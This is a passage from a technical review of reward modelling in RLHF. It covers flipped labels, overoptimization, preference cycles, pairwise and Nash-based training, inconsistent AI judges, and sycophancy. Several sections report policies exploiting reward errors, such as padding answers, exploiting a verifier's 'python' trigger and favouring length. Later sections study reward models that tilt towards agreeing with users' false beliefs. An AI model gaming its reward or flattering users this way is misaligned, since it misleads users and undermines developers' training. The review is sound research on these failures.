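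Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, explain theoretically when a model should stay accurate despite label noise. They study direct preference optimization and related methods, and assume that the network represents prompts as two clusters pointing in different directions, with opposite responses preferred in the two clusters. If the clusters are tight and far apart, the share of new examples that the model gets wrong stays near zero until the flip rate e gets close to one half, and how close depends on the number of training examples. If the clusters are loose, the number of training examples needed grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2e)², ignoring logarithmic factors.

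They tested the theory by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on statements that express or reject particular attitudes. Accuracy held up under more noise on "willingness to make acausal trades", where the two clusters were far apart, than on "desire to remove safety precautions", where they were closer. The theorem applies only to training that stops while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value, so it does not cover a network that trains until it has memorized the flipped labels.

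None of this work tests exploitability directly. A reward model could rank nearly every test pair correctly and still badly overrate a few kinds of response that a policy would learn to produce.

### Optimizing against reward models trained on flipped labels

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) ran the most directly relevant experiment in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They rebuilt the synthetic set-up of Gao, Schulman and Hilton with public models. A 7-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold reward and labelled a pair of responses to each of 46,000 prompts. They then trained much smaller reward models on these labels, either unchanged or with 25% flipped.

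In each arm, they trained five reward models that differed only in random seed, which set the scoring layer's initial weights and the order of the training data. They optimized a policy against each model separately and against all five combined. For best-of-n sampling, they drew up to 12,500 responses per prompt, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.4.

Some of the single reward models trained on identical, correct labels led to overoptimization and others did not, as one would expect from underspecification. Flipped labels are therefore not necessary for an exploit. Validation loss on unseen pairs did not show which models were exploitable, since the model with the highest loss was one that did not lead to overoptimization.

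Flipped labels did make overoptimization easier to see. When Coste and colleagues reproduced the earlier results on reward model size and data quantity, they used 25% noise because they had found the decline under best-of-n hard to observe without it. They could not sample enough responses to push the policy much further. The noise probably made the decline start earlier or go deeper, bringing it within the range they could test.

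The experiments also used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. With 25% label noise, stopping overoptimization of a single reward model required a KL penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final quality.

One can combine the five reward models by averaging their scores, taking the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average. Under best-of-n, all three improved final gold reward over single reward models, by up to about 30% without noise and up to about 75% with it. Plain averaging prevented overoptimization only without noise, while taking the lowest score or penalizing disagreement prevented it in both cases. Under PPO, the latter two methods also needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent overoptimization.

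The two cautious methods worked, so the exploited errors must have differed considerably from network to network. All five reward models were trained on the same flipped labels. If the flips had caused the same error in every network, all five would have overrated the same responses, and neither the lowest score nor the disagreement would have revealed it. The five models also disagreed much more at the start of PPO in the noisy arm than in the clean one. The noise seems to have left more room for the networks to err in different ways.

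A percentage gain depends on the baseline, and reward scores have no natural zero, so the jump from 30% to 75% doesn't measure how much exploitation noise adds. Coste and colleagues also counted how often the ensemble's response beat the single model's on the same prompt. With the disagreement penalty and best-of-n, the ensemble won 57.2% of the time without noise and 58.2% with it. Under PPO, it won 60.2% without noise and 63.0% with it, a difference smaller than the spread between runs. Either noise made the single models' failures worse without making them much more common, or the low baseline exaggerates the gain.

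The sample outputs support the same conclusion. After PPO against a single reward model, the policy answered a question about the airport nearest Seattle by repeating that the airport was a major hub for a variety of airlines. Coste and colleagues attribute this to a reward model that had learned to favour long answers regardless of content. Uniform flips favour neither long nor short answers, so they cannot have taught the model that preference and at most weakened the evidence that would have corrected it.

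Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) found similar results in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. Most standard methods overoptimized against reward models trained on clean synthetic labels. When the team added 15% noise to the training data of a 1.1-billion-parameter reward model, the gold reward fell for every method they tried.

Their own method still prevented overoptimization. It discourages the policy from writing tokens that would have been very unlikely at that point in the reward model's training data, but it does not correct labels. If the flipped labels had created many exploitable errors among familiar responses, keeping the policy close to such responses should not have helped so much. The noise more likely made the scores worse in general and the reward model less reliable on unfamiliar text. The evidence is thin because it comes from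 one noise rate and one reward model size.

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, varied the noise rate much more finely, from 5% to 50%, on summarization and dialogue. They trained the policy directly on the comparisons with direct preference optimization, so there was no separate reward model to exploit. They measured the trained policy's win rate against the starting policy, as judged by a larger gold reward model. Each extra 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when noise was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Even at 45% noise, the trained policy beat the starting one more than half the time.

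Gao, Alon and Metzler compared uniform flips with two kinds of noise that mostly affect close calls. In one, the simulated rater chose at random with odds that depended on the difference in gold reward. In the other, the rater saw the gold reward plus a random error. At equal noise rates, all three did about the same harm. A stronger KL penalty did not help and sometimes hurt. Since that penalty is the usual defence against overoptimization, this suggests that the noise mainly weakened the training signal. But they measured only the final win rate, which doesn't show whether quality rose and then fell during training.

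The reward models in the two overoptimization experiments ranged from 7 million to 2.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards. It isn't clear how the results carry over to larger models. A larger model usually generalizes better from the same labels, but it can also memorize flipped labels more easily.

### Mislabelled images and adversarial examples

Research on image classifiers explains in more detail how random label flips can create hidden weaknesses. An adversarial example is an image altered very slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) proved in *How benign is benign overfitting?* that memorizing label errors can make a classifier vulnerable to adversarial examples even when its accuracy on ordinary images is high.

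The proof assumes that most images fall into a limited number of small clusters, each containing only one true class. If some labels are flipped at random and the dataset is large enough, nearly every cluster will contain at least one mislabelled image. A classifier that fits all its training labels must give the wrong answer at that image. Every other image in the cluster is close to it, so a small alteration can turn any of them into the mislabelled one. With 100 clusters of equal size and 1% of labels flipped, about 76,000 training images give a 95% chance that every cluster is vulnerable.

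Sanyal and colleagues tested this on randomly distorted copies of one handwritten 0 and one handwritten 1. At some noise rates, error on ordinary test images stayed near zero while error on adversarial examples rose sharply. Most of the successful attacks were close to mislabelled training images. After 20 iterations, the network had learned the correctly labelled images but not the mislabelled ones, and there were few adversarial examples. By iteration 160, it had fitted both and was much more vulnerable.

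Training methods designed to resist adversarial examples fit fewer of the flipped labels. When Sanyal and colleagues assigned random labels to 15% of a standard set of handwritten digits, ordinary training fitted every label. A network trained to resist adversarial examples failed to fit 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels.

But removing the label errors does not make a classifier robust. Ordinary training favours simple boundaries between classes, and a simple boundary can classify every training image correctly while passing very close to many of them. Sanyal and colleagues constructed a case with no label noise in which every straight-line boundary that fits the data is vulnerable, but a more complicated boundary is not. Training on finer categories, such as separate classes for different kinds of animal, made photograph classifiers less vulnerable, even when they were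 tested only on the broad categories. Bad labels and poor generalization, the two concerns about reward models, thus both weaken image classifiers.

*A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise* (Paleka and Sanyal, 2022) extends the theorem to much more general data, without assuming clusters of a single class. Paleka and Sanyal also show that the theorem falls far short of explaining practice. By a rough calculation, it requires about 10^784 training images for handwritten digits, but earlier experiments had found the effect with 50,000. They prove that no better guarantee is possible without further assumptions about the data or the classifier, and suggest that the way neural networks generalize amplifies the harm.

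They also found that, in theory, uniform flips are almost as harmful as flips chosen by an attacker, given slightly more data and slightly larger alterations. In their experiments, human labelling mistakes did less damage than uniform flips at the same rate. This is plausibly because people mostly mislabel ambiguous images near the boundary between classes, while uniform flips can also put wrong labels in the middle of a clear-cut class.

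The parallel with reward models is closest on accuracy. Sanyal and colleagues' classifiers did well on ordinary tests despite having errors that a search could find, and the reward models in Shen and colleagues' study might have had similar errors. If human mistakes are also milder than uniform flips in preference data, experiments that flip 25% of labels at random overstate the harm. Raters do disagree most on close calls, but Gao, Alon and Metzler found no advantage for noise concentrated there. However, they measured the policy's quality, not its vulnerability to attack.

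In other respects the parallel is weak. Both theorems assume a classifier that fits every training label. Coste and colleagues trained their reward models for five passes over the data, and Dai and colleagues trained theirs for two, but neither paper establishes that the models memorized the flipped labels. An attacker on an image classifier can adjust every pixel in whatever direction works best, while a policy has to write text and is usually penalized for straying from its normal style. Any wrong answer counts as a success for the attacker, but only errors that overrate worse responses make a reward model exploitable.

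### Can the policy turn the error into reward?

Developers often train language models on mathematics and code with a verifier, a program or model that checks each answer and rewards it if it passes. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies on the effects of verifier errors and similarly concluded that the error rate matters less than whether the policy can find and reproduce the error.

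For random mistakes, the useful signal shrinks by the factor

$$J = 1 - \rho^{+} - \rho^{-}$$

where the two rates are the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts and the share of correct answers that it rejects. If both equal e, J is 1 − 2e, the same factor by which flips shrink a preference. In theory, learning slows down while J is positive, stops at zero and goes backwards below it. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a Qwen model rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test although the rewards on 40% of the questions were reversed, against 75.9% with correct rewards. A Llama model collapsed at 30% in the same study, so the theory does not capture everything.

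Mistakes that the policy can trigger can be far more destructive than random ones. In a controlled study by Egashira and colleagues, also covered in the review, a verifier for arithmetic problems wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". The model trained with this verifier solved only 0.6% of problems on its first attempt, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. Another trigger worked only half the time, and the policy did not learn to exploit it because it yielded too little reward compared with solving the problem.

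Gupta and Joshi mostly leave out reward models trained on human preferences, and 44 of the 46 studies in their review that trained a policy used a Qwen model. Random noise also affects these reward models differently from verifiers. A verifier that errs at random may reject an answer now and accept the same answer later, so the policy has no pattern to learn. Random flips in preference data happen once, before the reward model is trained, and whatever the model learns from them becomes a stable feature of its scores. A policy can exploit that feature if it can produce the responses whose scores are affected. Reward models trained on data with the same flip rate may therefore differ greatly in exploitability, as Coste and colleagues' reward models did even without flips.

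## What happens when one score is fitted to preferences that form a cycle?

Labels can contradict each other even if no rater makes a mistake. If three consistent raters hold the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, then two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in the 1780s, and a loop of majority preferences is now called a Condorcet cycle.

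### How common are Condorcet cycles?

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, require only that a reward model give the higher score, by any margin, to whichever of two responses a majority prefers. They prove that, if there are no exact ties, such scores exist if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. Without ties, any cycle of more than three responses also contains a cycle of three, so checking triples is enough.

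In a simulation that randomly split a population among the six possible rankings of three responses, about 6% of the splits produced a cycle. Three raters who each pick a ranking at random produce a cycle in 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or 5.6%. Ten responses contain 120 triples, so three such raters would produce nearly seven cyclic triples on average.

Liu and colleagues also prove that with three or more raters, the chance of at least one cycle approaches certainty exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. One version of the theorem assumes that every rater is equally likely to hold any ranking, so no response is favored. The more general version uses the Luce model, in which each response has a positive weight and a rater builds a ranking by drawing responses one at a time with probability proportional to weight. This version requires all weights to lie within a fixed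 range.

The theorem is weak evidence about real raters. Under the Luce model, a response with weight λ₁ ranks above one with weight λ₂ with probability λ₁/(λ₁ + λ₂), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with scores equal to the logarithms of the weights. In a large population of such raters, the majority prefers the response with the higher weight, so there are no cycles apart from ties. The theorem's cycles occur by chance in a panel of fixed size, and a reward model trained on enough of these raters' labels would recover the right scores. Cycles that persist as more raters are added require groups of people who want different things, as in Condorcet's example.

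### A cycle worked through

In that example, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. The log-odds of a preference are the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, and the Bradley–Terry model sets them equal to the difference in scores. Here each preference has log-odds of log 2, or 0.69, so the sum around the loop is

$$\log 2 + \log 2 + \log 2 = 3\log 2 \approx 2.08$$

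For any scores, however, the sum is

$$(r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A) = 0$$

No set of scores can fit all three preferences, so the fitted scores are a compromise. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, each response wins half its comparisons and all three get the same score. The reward model then predicts an even split on every pair. Its average loss is 0.693 per comparison, the same as if the labels were coin flips, while a model that predicted the true probabilities would average 0.637.

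Now suppose nobody compares A with C. The scores can fit the other two pairs perfectly, with A scoring log 2 above B and B scoring log 2 above C. A then scores 2 log 2 above C, so the model predicts that people prefer A to C 80% of the time, when they actually do so only a third of the time. Even if raters do compare A with C, but half as often as they compare each of the other pairs, the model still predicts that people prefer A 58% of the time.

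The reward model therefore turns the cycle into a ranking that depends on which pairs the raters happened to see. A ranks first if they never compared A with C, B if they never compared A with B, and C if they never compared B with C. Reinforcement learning can greatly magnify the score differences. With a drift penalty of β = 0.1, a score difference of 2 log 2 between A and C multiplies the odds of A against C by about a million.

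Longer chains can produce larger errors. Suppose an answer has five drafts, each slightly more confident in tone than the last. Raters prefer each draft to the one before it two-thirds of the time, but they prefer the first draft to the fifth because the difference in tone has become too large to ignore. If they compare only neighbouring drafts, each step adds log 2 to the score, and the reward model gives the fifth draft a 94% chance of beating the first. A policy can raise its score by moving from the first draft to the fifth, which people like less. The reward model is exploitable even though every label is honest and the scores fit every compared pair exactly. Comparing the first draft with the fifth would reveal the problem.

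### What the score measures when people disagree

When raters compare all pairs equally often, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their total wins, which is why uniform flips left the ranking intact. In voting theory this total is the Borda count. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, examine what it means for reward models when a hidden context z, such as the rater's identity or circumstances, affects the labels. Both the Borda count and expected utility can be written as an average over contexts:

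$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\,g_z(u(a,z))\,\right]$$

Here u(a, z) is the value of response a in context z. For expected utility, g leaves that value unchanged. For the Borda count, g converts it into the share of alternative responses that are worth less in the same context. This share cannot exceed 1, so the Borda count gives too little weight to strong feelings. In one of Siththaranjan and colleagues' examples, preference learning underweights the interest of a minority of low-income students who care a great deal about information on Pell Grants, a form of US student aid.

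The response with the highest Borda count can also differ from the majority's choice when there is no cycle. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the others, so a score that puts A first would satisfy Liu and colleagues' condition. But B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, which total 1.4, while A wins 60% of each, which total 1.2. Bradley–Terry training therefore puts B first. This is arguably a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks B last.

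Totals also depend on which other responses are in the pool. If someone adds a near-copy of C to the original cycle and raters compare all pairs equally often, B moves to the top because it now has two opponents it usually beats. The same thing can happen when developers retrain a reward model on the policy's latest responses. If the policy mostly writes C, B will look best. Once the policy moves to B, A will look best, and then C will again. Repeated retraining can go round the cycle indefinitely, even though each step follows what most raters prefer.

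### Would a richer representation help?

In most reward models, a language model turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a small final layer turns the embedding into a score. Two responses with the same embedding get the same score. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows how this affects the fit to pooled preferences.

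They start from the excess loss, which is the reward model's loss minus the loss of an ideal model that knows the true share of people who prefer each response in every pair. Call the true share p̄. Call p̃ the average of p̄ over all pairs that have the same two embeddings. The excess loss is then exactly

$$\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p \,\|\, \tilde p)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde p \,\|\, \sigma(\Delta r))\right]$$

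where σ(Δr) is the preference that the scores predict. The first term is the embedding loss, the information that disappears when different responses share an embedding. The second is the agreement cost, the mismatch between the remaining preferences and the best predictions that the scores make. The split is exact because the score depends only on the embedding, so averaging over pairs with identical embeddings removes nothing that the score could have used.

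The cycle shows how the two terms trade off. If A and C share an embedding, their results against B average out to an even split, because A beats B two-thirds of the time and C beats B one-third. Equal scores then fit perfectly, so the agreement cost is zero, but the embedding loss is 0.057 per comparison between different responses. If all three responses have separate embeddings, the embedding loss is zero, but no score can fit the cycle, and the agreement cost is 0.057. More generally, Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound on the agreement cost that grows with the square of the log-odds sum around each triple.

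Dong and colleagues measured the embedding loss and the agreement cost on Jester (people's ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of types of sushi) and MT-Bench (human judgements of chatbot conversations). They used pretrained text encoders to produce the embeddings and varied the number of dimensions. On all three datasets, more dimensions lowered the embedding loss and raised the agreement cost. The sum of the two was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions, and they conclude that the best size depends on the dataset.

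A simpler embedding can hide a cycle, but it does not by itself give a better fit. Dong and colleagues' theory assumes that each richer embedding preserves every distinction the simpler one made. Any score available with the simpler embedding is then still available with the richer one, so the lowest achievable total cannot rise. In the worked example, it is 0.057 with either embedding. If the measured total goes up, the scores were not the best possible fit. Dong and colleagues fitted their scores by gradient descent, and in their tests of direct preference optimization they took the scores from a fixed policy.

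Dong and colleagues also considered repeated rounds in which developers refit the reward model and shift the policy towards higher-scoring responses. Neither term is guaranteed to fall, and in a ten-round test on synthetic data the total rose. They show that the process can settle only when every response the policy still produces has the same score. They treat this as a failure, but it is less alarming than that because their update has no penalty for drifting away from a reference policy, so it keeps changing the policy as long as one response outscores another. A policy that always gave the same excellent answer would also meet the condition.

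### Models that can represent a cycle

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls the transitivity that score-based models impose a "decisive disadvantage". Pairwise models don't impose it, because their log-odds need not sum to zero around a loop. Most pairwise models read both responses together, so ranking ten responses takes at least 45 passes through the network, one for each pair. The general preference model needs only ten, because it processes each response separately and then combines the results with a formula that takes little compute.

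*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* compares a general preference model with an ordinary reward model on four sets of cyclic preferences, built from UltraFeedback's ratings for honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness and instruction-following. The general preference model predicted 100% of the preferences correctly in every set, while the ordinary model predicted between 50% and 63%. A single score can predict at most 67% correctly, because any ranking must get at least one pair in a three-way cycle wrong. The researchers built the cycles into the data, so the result shows that the general preference model can represent cycles, but not that cycles are common among real raters.

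The simplest version of the general preference model places responses on a circle, where each response beats everything in the half-circle to one side of it. Three responses that form a cycle cannot all fit inside a half-circle, so no response can beat all three. The model therefore cannot represent an excellent answer that beats three flawed ones that form a cycle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* proves that adding dimensions solves this for some cycles, but that no fixed number of dimensions is enough for all of them.

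The solution it proposes is to add an ordinary score. The log-odds that response i beats response j become

$$s_{ij} = (r_i - r_j) + c_{ij}$$

where the first part is transitive and c is the cyclic part. One can compute such a split by averaging each response's log-odds against all the responses and using that average as its score. Whatever remains is cyclic. In Condorcet's example every average is zero, so the preferences are entirely cyclic.

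In a synthetic test with one dominant response and a three-way cycle, the models' accuracy rose from 50% to 75% as they learned which response was dominant, and then towards 100% as they learned the cycle. The combined model completed the first stage faster than the general preference model. Its gains were small on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench. With a 2-billion-parameter base model, the combined model scored 57.6%, against 56.4% for the best general preference model and 55.9% for Bradley–Terry. With an 8-billion-parameter base, it scored 71.0% and the other two each scored 70.1%.

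It is also unclear whether the gains came from modeling cycles. The split requires the lists of numbers in the cyclic part to average to zero, but in a trained model they did not. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* acknowledges that the cyclic part may have learned some of the ordinary ranking. The combined model may have done better just because it had another way to express which answer is better.

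### Learning an equilibrium instead of a score

A pairwise model doesn't give the policy a single number to maximize, so developers need a different training goal. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) treats training as a game between two policies. Each policy writes a response, and the learned preference model estimates the probability that people would prefer one to the other. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither can gain by changing while the other stays the same. Ignoring the penalties for drift, no other policy can beat an equilibrium policy more than half the time according to the preference model.

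In the worked cycle, a policy that always writes A loses to C two-thirds of the time. The equilibrium is to write A, B and C each a third of the time, because any response then wins half its comparisons against the policy. Liu and colleagues prove that, when there are no exact ties, the equilibrium is a single response only if a majority prefers that response to every other. Otherwise the policy must mix at least three responses. They regard this mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences, since a policy that fully maximizes a score tends to produce only one response.

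However, minorities do not always benefit. In the example with the 60% and 40% groups, the equilibrium policy always writes A, which the smaller group ranks last, while a score-based policy would favour B. Which policy is better depends on how one thinks a system should treat people who disagree.

Training a policy through the game is also harder than training one on a score. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, explain that the algorithm has to minimize over one policy while maximizing over the other, so its updates must be cautious for the final policy to converge. They report that a Nash-trained policy won 59.8% of comparisons with a conventionally trained one on a summarization task. This is a clear advantage, but the result doesn't show how much of it came from representing cycles.

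### Cycles in the verdicts of AI judges

Many developers now use language models to label preferences, and these labels can also contain cycles. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) had three models from 2024 and 2025 compare long answers to questions. The models' verdicts formed cycles at a rate of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4-Scout and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5-flash.

These rates are hard to compare with the 4% to 8% that Xu and colleagues found for GPT-4-Turbo. Jahan and colleagues treat a triple as untestable if the first two verdicts already rule out a cycle, as when B beats both A and C. If they left such triples out of the total, a judge that chose at random would have a cycle rate of 50%, not 25%. All three judges were about equally accurate, agreeing with the human choice 68% to 69% of the time, although their cycle rates differed by a factor of three. Swapping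 the order of the answers lowered the accuracy of Gemini and Llama by about 2 percentage points but barely affected GPT-4o, so position bias may account for some of the extra cycles.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) propose another explanation in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. A model may have several consistent rankings and use different ones on different occasions. If so, its pooled answers can form cycles, just as the three raters' answers do. Chawla et al. asked seven models to compare every pair among 50 items in each of four tasks: judging jokes, choosing whom a runaway car should hit, comparing city populations and comparing isotope half-lives.

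If a judge has one fixed score for each item and adds independent noise, its choices must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. This condition is stricter than having no cycles. In nearly every combination of model and task, Chawla and colleagues found more violations than a single noisy ranking could explain. The violations remained when they looked at each prompt wording and presentation order separately.

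They then fitted a model in which each choice follows one of up to five rankings, with some noise. In most cases it predicted unseen comparisons at least as well as a single ranking did. On the car dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B used one ranking, while some other models used the equivalent of four or five. Human answers to these dilemmas also split between rankings. One that favored children and pregnant women accounted for 59% of comparisons, and one that favored law-abiding and high-status people accounted for 26%.

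Some of the rankings reflect confusion rather than values. One model placed Denver third by population among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge they cannot tell several rankings apart from noise that is correlated across comparisons. But if the models do have several rankings, a judge can follow a sensible ranking in each verdict and still supply labels that no single score fits.

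### Does keeping the cycles make exploitation less likely?

If the pairwise preferences are accurate, an equilibrium policy avoids the false rankings that a single score creates when raters compare some pairs more often than others. But the equilibrium ensures only that no other policy beats it under the learned preference model, so it doesn't protect against errors in that model. If the model wrongly predicts that raters prefer a padded answer to every alternative, the equilibrium policy always gives the padded answer.

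A pairwise model can also make more such errors than a score can, because it can set the preference for each pair separately. It doesn't solve the problem of missing comparisons either. In the example with five drafts, it could represent a preference for the first draft over the fifth, but labels that compare only neighbouring drafts would not train it to do so.

Results in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* suggest that exploitation can get worse in practice. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy for three rounds with either a Bradley–Terry model or a general preference model, using SPPO or GPO as the training method. GPT-4-turbo then compared the policy's answers with reference answers. The table gives the win rates after the third round, with Bradley–Terry first. The length-controlled rate adjusts for the judge's tendency to favour longer answers.

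| Preference model size and training method | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Extra length with the general preference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion, SPPO | 42.1% → 45.6% | 40.0% → 36.1% | 17% |
| 2 billion, GPO | 44.2% → 48.3% | 42.2% → 37.7% | 20% |
| 8 billion, SPPO | 40.9% → 41.6% | 42.6% → 39.5% | 22% |
| 8 billion, GPO | 38.6% → 41.5% | 40.4% → 39.0% | 65% |

In all four comparisons, the general preference model led to a higher raw win rate, longer answers and a lower win rate after the adjustment for length. This looks like a policy exploiting a preference for length. The ability to represent cycles may not be the cause, because the models also differ in how flexibly they fit ordinary preferences. Both training methods also score each response by its average result against a sample of the policy's other responses, so within any one round the policy still optimizes a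 single number.

The training schedule in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* multiplies the cyclic part by 1 − 1/√t in round t, for weights of 0, 0.29 and 0.42 in the first three rounds. It also gives the ordinary score extra weight. With the 2-billion-parameter preference model, the length-controlled win rate was 44.75% under this schedule and 43.0% when both parts had full weight throughout. The improvement may have come from the stronger ordinary score rather than the weaker cyclic part, but the best result came from a policy trained mostly on the transitive preferences.

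## Do biased or manipulated human judgements pass into the reward model?

Random label flips slow a reward model's learning, but more labels usually make up for them. When raters share a bias, more labels make the model more likely to learn the biased preference. Suppose a user states a false belief, and a response that corrects it deserves a score 0.5 higher than one that agrees. If raters' bias adds a full point to the agreeing response's score, that response leads by 0.5 and wins 62% of comparisons. The correcting response has a 13% chance of winning a majority of ten labels, and less than a 1% chance with a hundred.

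The best-studied bias of this kind is sycophancy, agreement with a user's false belief. Users are often right, so agreement is not always an error, and studies of sycophancy differ widely in how they account for this.

### From raters to scores to behaviour

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work backwards from the policy to the raters. They first take the reward model's scores as given. Let A be 1 if a response agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. The optimized policy weights each response's reference probability by e^(r/β), so its rate of agreement is the average of A·e^(r/β) divided by the average of e^(r/β), both over the reference policy's responses. Subtracting the original rate of agreement leaves

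$$\text{change in agreement} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\left(A,\ e^{r/\beta}\right)}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]}$$

Optimization therefore increases sycophancy exactly when agreeing responses have a larger average weight than correcting ones. The same rule holds for best-of-n, where a response's weight is the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher than it, raised to the power n − 1.

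Optimization can turn a modest bias in the labels into near-total sycophancy. For example, suppose the reference policy agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and raters choose any agreeing response over any correcting one 60% of the time. The log-odds of 60% are 0.41, so the reward model scores agreeing responses 0.41 higher. At β = 1 the optimized policy agrees 39% of the time, and at β = 0.1 it agrees 96% of the time. Best-of-16 sampling raises the rate to 99.7%, because it picks an agreeing response whenever the sixteen include one.

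The next step connects the scores to the raters. Only comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one can reveal a bias towards agreement, so Shapira and colleagues average the log-odds over all such mixed pairs:

$$B = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right]$$

Here y₁ agrees with the user and y₀ corrects the user. If raters' preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model, each log-odds equals a difference in scores, so B equals the average score of agreeing responses minus the average score of correcting ones. When the drift penalty is heavy, e^(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and sycophancy rises if B is positive and falls if B is negative. B measures a preference for whatever the user believes, so it can be positive for users on both sides of a dispute, and balancing a dataset politically would not remove that preference.

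B can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. If one agreeing response in ten in the example is grovelling and loses 99% of its comparisons, while the other nine still win 60%, agreement wins 54% of mixed pairs overall. But B is −0.09, because the heavy losses outweigh the many narrow wins. With β at 11 or more, optimization makes the policy less sycophantic. At β = 1 it raises agreement from 30% to 37%, and at β = 0.1 to 96%, because the policy drops the grovelling responses and keeps the other agreeing ones. B predicts only the effect of gentle optimization, and Shapira and colleagues warn that a few extreme scores can reverse the direction under stronger optimization.

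They also prove a weaker result for preferences that no set of scores fits. The gap in average scores is then at least

$$B - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

where ε is the reward model's average error in predicting mixed pairs, and all the probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. With an average error of 5 percentage points and probabilities between 10% and 90%, B must exceed 0.56 to guarantee a tilt towards agreement. If every agreeing response had the same advantage, it would have to win about 64% of the time. Below that level, the reward model can even lean the other way. Their counterexample has four responses and a positive B, but the fitted scores favour correction. The preferences in it contain a cycle, so the compromises described in the previous section can hide a rater bias as well as create false rankings.

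### What the reward models favoured

Shapira and colleagues then measured the tilt toward agreement in three public reward models with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons. They used factual questions to which a user had added a suggestion or a challenge, such as "Are you sure?". For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the supportive responses had the higher average score. The rate was similar across the three model sizes.

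They tested the prediction about behaviour with best-of-n sampling. They split the prompts by whether the reward model had scored the agreeing response higher, then drew new responses from a different policy. As n grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. Because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the responses, the test mainly shows that its preferences carry over from scripted responses to ordinary ones.

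The 30% to 40% figure may overstate the problem. The two sets of responses came from different instructions, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they may differ in warmth or confidence. The researchers also did not control for length. Some of the prompts contain no false belief. In one template, the user suggests the correct answer, and in one of the three prompts the researchers chose to illustrate the scores, the user asks for a favourite colour and suggests blue. Even if the figure is accurate, the reward models gave corrective responses the higher score on most prompts.

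Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is a feature of people's preferences and not a failure of reward modelling, but neither their theory nor their experiment can establish this. The theory assumes that the exact preference probabilities are known and that the reward model can give any response any score, which rules out generalization error. The experiment allows generalization error, but it measures only reward models and does not ask raters to judge the same responses, so the tilt towards sycophancy could have come from the raters or from the reward models.

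A reward model can develop a bias that is absent from its labels. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on HH-RLHF with half of the labels reversed at random, which leaves no information in them. Longer responses still scored higher, with a correlation of 0.39 between score and length, compared with 0.16 for the original labels. That preference cannot have come from the raters. A small reward model that lacks the information to judge a factual answer might similarly rely on tone, and score a confident, friendly falsehood above a hesitant correction.

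### Do raters themselves prefer agreement?

Sharma and colleagues (2023) looked for the bias in the labels in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF using 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, then fitted a logistic regression to predict which response the rater had chosen. The regression was right on 71.3% of unseen pairs, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data.

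Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Raters also rewarded truthfulness. No single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, but at β = 0.1 a change of that size is enough for an elevenfold change in the optimized policy's odds. The regression does not separate users who were right from users who were wrong, so part of the effect may be a reasonable preference for answers that agree with true statements.

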